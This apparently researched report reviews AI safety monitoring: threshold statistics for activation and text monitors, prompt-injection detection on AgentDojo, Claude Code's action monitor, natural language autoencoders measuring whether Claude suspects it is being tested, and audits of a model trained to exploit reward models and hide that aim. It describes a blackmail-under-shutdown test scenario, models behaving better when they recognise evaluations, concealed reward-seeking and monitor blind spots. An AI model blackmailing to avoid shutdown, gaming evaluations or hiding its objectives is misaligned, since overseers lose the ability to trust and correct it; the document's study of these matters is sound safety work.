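To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is at most α, the sample needs at least roughly 3/α cases that should not trigger an alarm. Tong and colleagues had already published the formula for classifiers in general, and Gao applied it to agents, with one case per task or scenario. If the sample is too small, Gao's procedure sets the alarm threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

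An operator with only the minimum must put the threshold above or level with every harmless score in the sample, which costs detections. A larger sample permits a lower threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest score, it breaks the limit only when fewer than r of the n cases score above t, so the condition becomes

Σ (n choose j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j) ≤ δ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

With 100 harmless cases and a 5% limit, the operator can set the threshold at the second-highest score, so only 1% of the sample exceeds it. With 372 cases, the operator can set it at the twelfth-highest score, and about 3% of the sample exceeds it. As the sample grows, the safety margin shrinks and the monitor catches more harmful cases.

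A monitor that gave random scores could also meet the limit, so the formula doesn't guarantee detection. The formula also requires independent cases drawn from the same population as future ones. A thousand steps from 20 tasks count as only 20 cases, and harmless tasks collected before a company gives its agent new tools may not resemble later ones. Even when these conditions hold, 1 sample in 20 may produce a threshold that breaks the limit, so a company that recalibrates often should expect to get one eventually.

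The limit also applies to the average over all tasks. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor's false alarm rate at the 5% limit was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. An organisation whose agents mostly use Slack would have had far more false alarms than it would expect from the overall rate.

A weaker guarantee needs less data. It keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over all the samples an operator might draw, rather than for nearly every sample. By Schirmer and colleagues' formula, this average guarantee needs only 1/α − 1 cases, where α is the limit, or 19 cases for a 5% limit and 9 for a 10% limit. But an operator has just one sample, and the risk that its true rate exceeds the limit is higher than under the stronger guarantee. With 23 harmless cases and the threshold at their highest score, the average guarantee holds at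 5%, yet there is a 31% chance that the true rate exceeds 5%. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stronger guarantee when one violation would be serious and enough data are available.

### Four tests of activation monitors

Gao applied the stronger guarantee to four data sets, with limits of 5% and 10%. In the table and results below, a case is called harmless if the event the monitor is meant to detect did not happen, whether or not that event is dangerous.

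| Test | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case | Harmless cases for setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Whether a request concerns a high-stakes situation | One request | 69 |
| Refusals | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse, before it starts to answer | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's hidden instructions | Ten attempts at one scenario | 100 |
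| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent will fail a task in web-based business software | All runs of one task template | 23 |

The best monitor for high-stakes requests combined activations with the text and had an AUROC of 0.957. It detected 64% of these requests at the 5% false alarm limit and 74% at the 10% limit. The combined monitor for refusals had an AUROC of 0.935 and detection rates of 72% and 78% at the same limits. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the official training set, but removing them changed the detection rates by less than two percentage points.

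For AgentDojo, Gao used an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model. The monitor read the activations just after the agent received the attacker's text and before its next action. Of the 82 scenarios with usable attempts, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 counted in both groups.

Gao had planned two ways of reading the activations. A monitor that averaged them over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.92 for telling unsafe attempts from safe ones. It caught none of the 38 unsafe cases when false alarms were limited to 5%, and four when the limit was 10%. The main monitor read only the final token and had a lower AUROC of 0.80, measured on whole cases. It caught two unsafe cases at the 5% limit and 20 at the 10% limit. But the threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced 14 false alarms in 75 cases, or 18.7%.

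On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874 but never raised an alarm, because Gao had only 23 harmless task templates for setting the threshold and even a 10% false alarm limit needs at least 29. Reporting a false alarm rate of zero without giving this reason would be misleading.

Before analysing these results, Gao required a monitor to detect at least 80% of positive cases at both limits, and none did. The 80% threshold was Gao's own choice.

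### Too little data, too much overlap, or a shift

Monitors can miss such a target for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. ST-WebAgentBench is a clear case of too little data. The test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, but steps from the same task template are not independent. Collecting more templates would provide enough data to set a threshold and find out how well the monitor works.

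More data would help less with the refusals, because the two groups' scores overlap. Without any safety margin in its threshold for a 5% false alarm limit, the activation monitor would have detected 75% of refusals instead of 72%. Some overlap is normal even when the AUROC is high. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 detects only 78% of cases at a 5% false alarm rate.

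The result for high-stakes requests seems to combine both problems. With 69 harmless cases, Gao had to set the threshold for the 5% limit at the highest score, and the actual false alarm rate was only 0.7%. At the threshold for the 10% limit, the monitor caught 74% of high-stakes requests with a false alarm rate of 2.3%, well within 5%. A larger sample would therefore probably have let the monitor catch more than 64% while staying within the 5% limit.

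Two high-scoring harmless cases in a hundred can make a monitor useless at a strict false alarm limit, even though they barely lower its AUROC. In the AgentDojo test, the 5% threshold was the second-highest of 100 harmless scores. Since the averaging monitor caught nothing, two harmless cases must have scored at least as high as every unsafe attempt. Counting by case makes such high scores more likely, because each harmless case takes the highest score among up to ten safe attempts.

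Developers can train a probe specifically for the range of false alarm rates they can accept. When Gao did this for refusals, with false alarm rates up to 10%, detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, even though the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. Picking the probe with the higher AUROC would therefore have given the worse alarm. However, Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

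The 18.7% false alarm rate on AgentDojo has another cause. There were enough harmless cases to set a threshold for a 10% limit, and Gao calculates that if these and the test cases came from the same population, 14 or more false alarms in 75 test cases would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The populations must have differed, probably because Gao deliberately used different user tasks for the two sets. Collecting more of the same threshold-setting data would not have corrected this difference.

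False alarm rates can stay closer to the intended limit when the tasks stay the same. Huang and colleagues trained a text-only monitor to predict when an agent would fail, and set its threshold for a 10% false alarm limit using the weaker, average guarantee. To set it, they used between 136 and 1,111 successful runs, depending on the benchmark, from the same collections of tasks as the test runs. Average false alarm rates per run were between 7% and 13%. On a benchmark that simulates customer service, the rate was above 10% in every configuration, so false alarms can somewhat exceed the limit even when the tasks come from the same collection.

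### What activations add to the text

Gao built a text-only monitor for each test as a baseline without access to activations. The monitor for high-stakes requests used the words in the request. The monitors for the other tests also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is larger than the models being monitored.

In principle, activations contain no information about the outcome that isn't in the text. The model computes them from the text by a fixed procedure, so someone with the same text and unlimited computing power could calculate them too. Activations can only make the information easier to extract. This assumes that the text-only monitor receives everything the model received, including any hidden instructions from the developer.

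The table gives detection rates, with the actual false alarm rates in brackets.

| Test and limit | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, 5% | 37.7% (0.3%) | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.2% (0.7%) |
| High-stakes requests, 10% | 66.6% (5.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals, 5% | 61.3% (4.7%) | 71.9% (1.8%) | 71.9% (2.4%) |
| Refusals, 10% | 74.1% (11.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
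| AgentDojo, 5% | 5.3% (2.7%) | 5.3% (0%) | 2.6% (0%) |
| AgentDojo, 10% | 57.9% (20.0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |

Adding activations helped on the first two tests. At the 5% limit, detection of high-stakes requests rose by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). At the 10% limit, it rose by 8 points, but the interval included zero. The combined monitor caught almost as many high-stakes requests with 0.7% false alarms as the text-only monitor did with 5%. Detection of refusals rose by 11 points at the 5% limit and 4 points at the 10% limit, and both intervals excluded zero.

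The larger gain was over the weaker baseline, a monitor based on words alone. Such a monitor can easily miss that a request is serious, and a language model given the same request might have achieved much of the same gain. The smaller gain for refusals is more convincing because the text-only monitor there could use the larger model's predictions.

On AgentDojo, the monitor that combined activations with text caught the same 22 unsafe cases as the text-only monitor at the 10% false alarm limit, with the same number of false alarms. On ST-WebAgentBench, adding activations to the text raised the AUROC by 0.02, which is within the margin of error. Activations therefore helped monitors classify single requests but gave no clear benefit in either test with agents.

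Two agent tests are too few to conclude that activations are useless for monitoring agents. Both used a 7-billion-parameter model and read a single layer, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack. Both also fell slightly short of their sample targets. AgentDojo produced 38 unsafe cases instead of the planned minimum of 40, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 harmless templates in the test instead of 29. The other two tests are weaker for a different reason, which is that Gao designed the analysis when earlier results on the same benchmarks were already known. None of the four tests included attackers who adapt to the monitor.

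### Errors in tool calls

Results from larger models suggest that model size matters. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect mistakes in tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to operate other software. A model might call a tool that doesn't exist, leave out a required detail or enter the wrong date. An ordinary program can catch some of these mistakes, but not a wrong date in the correct format.

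The researchers ran 18 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 examples each. They excluded from the main analysis any model that made mistakes in 20% or more of its calls. They trained a probe on every fifth layer, using the activations at the last token of the call. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and those on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion. The middle and later layers generally worked best.

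With thresholds that caught 90% of the errors, probes on the later layers of the 70-billion-parameter models raised false alarms on about 34% of correct calls on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between models. Probes on the smaller models did so on 50% to 60%.

The four 70-billion-parameter models made mistakes in about 11% of their calls. At that rate, 1,000 calls would include about 113 errors. The probe would catch 102 of them and raise about 300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. If the false alarms were independent, a task with five correct calls would have an 87% chance of at least one, and an agent that stopped at every alarm would usually stop before finishing the task.

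The 34% figure is also imprecise. Each model's test set had about 225 calls, and for a typical 70-billion-parameter model about 25 of them were errors. The threshold for 90% detection therefore depends on which two or three errors the probe misses.

The probes could, however, recognise kinds of mistakes they had not been trained on, which an operator would want. Yeats and colleagues trained some probes on wrong values, missing details and unreadable output, then tested them on invented tools, unnecessary calls and data of the wrong type. Many of these probes had an AUROC above 0.75, as did many probes trained on the second group of mistakes and tested on the first. Transfer was better on larger models. The study did not include a text-only monitor, so we can't tell how much of this ability depends on access to the activations.

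### What an alarm does to the task

Gao did not measure the downsides of reviewing or blocking an agent's actions, so we can't tell from the results whether a false alarm rate of 18.7% would be tolerable. That depends on what happens to a harmless task after an alarm. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this for monitors that try to rescue failing agents.

They trained a small language model to read an agent's steps and predict failure, which it did with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The researchers ran the same tasks with and without these interventions. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, r the share of those that the interventions rescue, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that they ruin. The success rate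 then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only when

p > d / (r + d)

This has the same form as the cost rule for single items, with ruined tasks replacing the cost of false alarms and rescued tasks replacing the cost of misses.

On HotpotQA, an agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded on 64% of tasks by itself and on 38.5% with the best version of the interventions. GLM-4.7 lost nothing with its best version. The interventions helped only on a simulation of household chores that the agents nearly always failed. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, they rescued about 12% of failing tasks and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so they could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full experiment its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a monitor that predicted failures perfectly would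 have added only 4 to 8 percentage points.

An accurate alarm is of little use if it comes too late. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a simple statistical check caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks with no more than 10% false alarms. But on average, it caught them with only 4% to 8% of the run left, when most of the damage or wasted work would already have happened.

Companies can make false alarms much less disruptive by letting the agent continue after one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's programming agent. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not its activations, and blocks actions that seem to go beyond what the user authorised. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced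 this to 0.4%.

Even a 0.4% false alarm rate would be a problem if each false alarm ended the session. In a session with 100 checked actions, the chance of at least one would be 33% if false alarms were independent. Anthropic instead tells the agent why it blocked the action and lets it look for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

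The second check also let through more of the dangerous actions. Of 52 real actions that exceeded an agent's authority, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers the full system a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve every action themselves.

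## Measuring whether Claude knew it was being tested

Before release, a developer has to predict a model's behaviour from tests, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model realised it was being tested. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers check whether Claude blackmails him. A refusal is less reassuring if Claude thought the story was a safety test, because it may show only how Claude behaves when it thinks someone is grading it.

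Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests. Its developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such situations, by the same formula that sets the minimum sample for an alarm. If the developer discards 430 tests that the model recognised as tests, 570 remain and the limit rises to about 0.5%. If the model recognised 900 and the developer discards those, the limit rises to about 3%.

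Discarding tests that the model recognised is a cautious choice, because suspicion can change behaviour in either direction. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model took more covert actions when researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and fewer when they added them. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the evaluation itself, heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks that a model's idea of what is being tested may help explain the gap. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

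A developer can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of suspicion in Claude's activations.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their tool a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives the studied model's activation for one token at one layer and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the numbers. With h for the original activation and ĥ for the reconstruction,

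error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − error / average of ‖h − mean of h‖²

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each piece. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the answers. The reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

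Neither stage rewards the verbaliser for being right about what the model was thinking. Claude's answers in the warm start were guesses based on the text alone, and reinforcement learning penalises a false sentence only if it makes the reconstruction worse. Unlike a linear probe, the verbaliser can also add inferences of its own. For example, if it detects signs of a chemistry question, it could add details that are typical of chemistry exams.

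Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code, in which words didn't have their ordinary meanings, by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

They also tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations should encode, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five of these tests improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore compare one NLA with another and don't show that an NLA is better than reading the conversation.

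### Fifty tokens and one flag

To measure suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers processed each transcript in four steps:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from Claude's responses, leaving out its tool calls.
2. Have the verbaliser describe the activation at each token.
3. Have an automatic grader decide, for each description, whether it shows awareness of an evaluation.
4. Flag the transcript if the grader says yes to at least one of the 50.

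A separate grader checked whether Claude had mentioned a test in its own words. The researchers described only a sample of tokens, partly because each description takes about 500 tokens, so 50 take about 25,000. They consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

Researchers compared seven alignment tests and nine capability tests with transcripts from real use. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives some of the rates.

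| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Claude.ai conversations from users who allowed training on them | under 1% |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the flagged share for Claude Code, 4%, as an approximate noise floor. The flagged share was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced any suspicion that it was being tested. Claude never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding transcripts.

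The grader had to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format, and the difference can be very fine. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions), but not a description that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam format. A person can recognise an exam-style question without believing they are sitting an exam, so some of the awareness measured on the capability tests may be recognition of a familiar format.

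The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude openly said it suspected a test. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the remark about a test was a small part of them. If 1% of the tokens reflect the suspicion, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including at least one. Sampling is only part of the problem, because even tokens next to the remark had descriptions that did not mention a test.

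### What 97% agreement and 2 in 50 establish

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them, which leaves five or six disagreements. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.94 if half of the descriptions showed awareness, but only about 0.68 if 5% did.

The agreement rate also concerns single descriptions, while a transcript has 50 chances to be flagged. Suppose all the disagreements were false alarms and the grader made such errors independently on 3% of descriptions. By the formula for false alarms over a whole task, it would flag

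1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

of transcripts in which Claude suspected nothing.

The results from real use rule out an error rate that high, at least for ordinary conversations. The grader flagged only 4% of transcripts, so it could have wrongly accepted no more than about 1 description in 1,200, again assuming independent errors. A hand check of 186 descriptions can't measure a rate that low, because it would most likely contain no such error. The disagreements were probably misses, or borderline descriptions of a kind more common in tests than in real use.

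If the borderline descriptions come mainly from tests, using ordinary conversations as the baseline underestimates the noise floor. A better comparison for a science benchmark would be real conversations in which students ask for help with exam questions. For the alignment tests, the researchers included one demanding comparison, a set of real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks. The share of these that the measure marked as showing test awareness was also low, though above zero.

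The noise floor is imprecise. With 2 flags in 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test on which the measure flags 6% of transcripts isn't clearly above the floor. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the measure reacts to the subject of testing, whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested. Even if those two flags were disregarded, leaving none in 50 transcripts, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

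This makes the count of 10 tests out of 16 hard to interpret. If each test had 50 transcripts and the true noise rate were 4%, about 5 of the 16 would exceed 5% by chance. At a noise rate of 10%, which is also within the interval, about 14 would.

The individual rates are better evidence. If each rate came from 50 transcripts, the 26% on SWE-bench Verified would be clearly above the 4% for Claude Code sessions. The 16% on the destructive-coding test would be borderline, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The rate of under 1% for Claude.ai makes a high noise rate less likely, although ordinary chats are a less suitable comparison for coding tests than Claude Code sessions.

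The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each description in the destructive-coding test had the same independent chance of a flag, the 16% measured with 50 tokens would have been about 3% with 10 tokens and about 50% with 200. In practice, suspicion probably clusters in certain transcripts, which would narrow the range. Even so, the 16% can't be read as the share of tests that Claude recognized as tests.

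### Three checks without a right answer

Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so there were no correct labels to check the measure against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make Claude more or less suspicious and checked whether the flagged share moved as expected. For example, they compared tests with real use.

In another experiment, the researchers strengthened or weakened Claude's internal representation of being tested. They gave Claude a prompt saying it was being tested and a matching prompt that did not, and took the difference between the activations. Adding this difference to the activations at every layer (a technique called steering) should make Claude more suspicious, and subtracting it should make Claude less so. On all six tests they tried, the flagged share rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it. This also happened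 on GPQA and on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, where Claude never mentioned a test.

The researchers also re-examined transcripts from the original audit of Opus 4.6, which had applied negative steering of increasing strength on nine alignment tests. On six of them, measured suspicion was almost zero before steering. On the other three, the flagged share and Claude's remarks about tests both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

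Steering is good evidence that the verbaliser can read this direction in the activations, but weaker evidence about an unsteered model. The added vector comes from a prompt about testing, and the researchers presumably added it at the layer the verbaliser reads, among others, so the verbaliser may simply have described what they added.

For the third check, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests. Several differences were within the margin of error, and a test that started near zero had little room to fall.

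Rewriting a prompt also removes the features that make it look like an exam. The original chemistry question had four lettered options, and the new version had none. The flagged share would therefore fall whether the measure tracked Claude's suspicion or the verbaliser responded only to the benchmark format. A further test could separate these explanations by keeping the exam format while giving Claude a convincing reason to believe a real student had sent the question.

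Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They say that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being evaluated 20% of the time, and they call the rule of one flag in 50 tokens arbitrary. They recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions.

A relative measure is enough to decide which of two versions of a test is more realistic. Comparing two different tests is riskier, since transcript length and subject matter can also affect the rate. A developer also can't use a relative measure to work out how many of 1,000 good results to discard, because that depends on the actual share of tests that Claude recognised as tests.

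Asking Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would take less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that Claude, seeing the whole conversation, could work out an answer that had not occurred to it earlier, and that a deceptive model could lie. They accept that a linear probe might avoid both problems, which makes it an obvious baseline for deciding whether an NLA is worth the extra compute.

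### False statements in the descriptions

The verbaliser often makes false claims about the text that Claude was reading, and these are easy to check. One description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a conversation about a rhyming couplet, but nothing like them appeared in the conversation. When the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had another model check its claims, 64% of the claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about finer details. False claims were usually related to the subject. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA named a real historical source that the passage did not mention.

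A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to isolated details.

"This is a safety evaluation context" is a claim about a theme, which is the more reliable kind of claim. However, the rule for flagging transcripts doesn't follow the researchers' own advice about repetition, because a single mention among 50 descriptions is enough. If 0.5% of descriptions were independent false alarms, the rule would wrongly flag 22% of transcripts. Requiring two mentions would reduce this to about 3%, but would miss more cases in which the suspicion was brief.

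The accuracy figures also apply only to claims about the text. Claims about what Claude was thinking can't be checked against a known answer, so we don't know whether they are more or less reliable than claims about a passage's theme.

A later experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B suggests that an NLA can reconstruct well and still make false claims. The experimenters trained one NLA in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start descriptions false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged both trained NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

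| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after full training | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal system, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The two systems would have seemed about equally good based on variance explained alone. Reinforcement learning also made the normal system less truthful, which is worrying because this stage is supposed to connect the descriptions to the activations.

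One likely reason is that most of the useful information is in the last paragraph of a description, which covers the final token. Claude usually quoted the ending of the text correctly even when told to make everything false. An NLA trained on only the last paragraphs explained 67% of the variance, nearly as much as one trained on complete descriptions. The other paragraphs therefore have little effect on the score, but an auditor looking for suspicion would often be reading them.

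Another possibility is that the false statements varied with the text in a regular way. If Claude tended to invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for history, the reconstructor could learn to decode them.

The same experimenters found that training does remove some kinds of bias. They added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every warm-start description, and the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. When they instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions of the city fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 training steps and 0.6% after 200. A statement that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

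By this reasoning, training would probably remove a general habit of mentioning tests, but it might preserve a habit of mentioning them whenever a text resembles an exam, because those mentions give the reconstructor information about the activation. This kind of error would be the hardest to distinguish from real suspicion in Anthropic's measurements.

The Qwen results may not carry over to Claude. The experimenters used a much smaller model and a fifth of the training documents in the configuration they started from. Claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA were also true far more often, even though it explained less of the variance (61%) than either finished Qwen system. This is another reason not to treat reconstruction as a measure of truthfulness.

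### How Anthropic uses the descriptions

Anthropic's researchers mostly use NLAs to find hypotheses, which they then test by other means. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before Claude switched to it, often before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This conclusion would stand even if many details in the NLA descriptions were wrong, because the researchers confirmed it from the training data.

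In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the description at that token referred to deception. Someone relying on this description alone might have accused Claude of planning to mislead the user. The descriptions of earlier tokens did not mention deception, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of features on the output supported part of this account. It showed that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result more than on the tool's.

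Researchers can also test a description by changing it. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, so the description had evidently captured something that affected Claude's choice. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

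Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, to catch reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This limit seems sensible, given how often the descriptions contain false claims. An investigator can check a doubtful claim before acting on it, but an automatic defence may have to act immediately.

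Anthropic also reports measures of suspicion in its system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the card for Mythos 5.2 uses a different procedure from the one for Opus 4.6. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal evidence connects the suspicion to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

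The 43% isn't comparable with the 16% and 26% for Opus 4.6, because the tests and criteria differ. It also needs its own noise floor, such as the share of real conversations that would score 6 or higher under the same procedure. Whether the rise from 36% to 43% is meaningful depends on the sample size. The difference would be well within the margin of error with 100 transcripts per model, but not with 1,000.

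cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour. A score of 6 does imply an effect, but only in the judge's opinion. If Claude refuses to do something harmful while its activations indicate that it suspects a test, it might have refused anyway. To find out, researchers would have to reduce the suspicion, as they did by steering in the audit of Opus 4.6, and see whether Claude's choices change.

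Anthropic does not base its release decisions on this measure alone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new models also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, and tests by outside organisations. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what earlier models had done in a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a reading of their activations.

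Rising suspicion also makes it harder to tell whether Claude is improving. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, gives figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. On an automated scale of misaligned behaviour, scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that growing awareness of evaluations makes these results harder to interpret. Some of the decline could come from models recognising more of the tests and behaving better in them, and Anthropic can't determine how much from a measure that is only relative.

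## Auditing a model with a planted objective: does the tool add anything?

Researchers have no known answer against which to check a measure of Claude's suspicion, but in other tests they can create one by training a model to pursue a hidden aim. They then ask auditors who don't know the aim to discover it, and can count how often the auditors succeed with and without a particular tool.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human ratings. Three of four research teams discovered the planted objective, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

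Four teams are too few to measure what one tool contributes, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents in 2025. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents used to plant the objective, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. The successful SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

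### Results with and without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar audit to test their NLA, the tool that translates activations into English. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training text included documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

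The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model, use its tools and submit a report. A report succeeded only if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, so listing the habits was not enough.

| Training data the auditor could search | Auditor without an NLA | Adding an SAE | Adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
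| None | under 3% success | no reliable gain | 12% to 15% success |
| Pretraining text only | search alone did well | no reliable gain | no gain |
| All training data | did worse than with pretraining text only | no reliable gain | success rose |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary. Without training data, the NLA made success at least four times as likely, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. At a 12% success rate, ten independent runs would include at least one success 72% of the time, compared with at most 26% at a rate of 3% or less. But in a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten reports was right.

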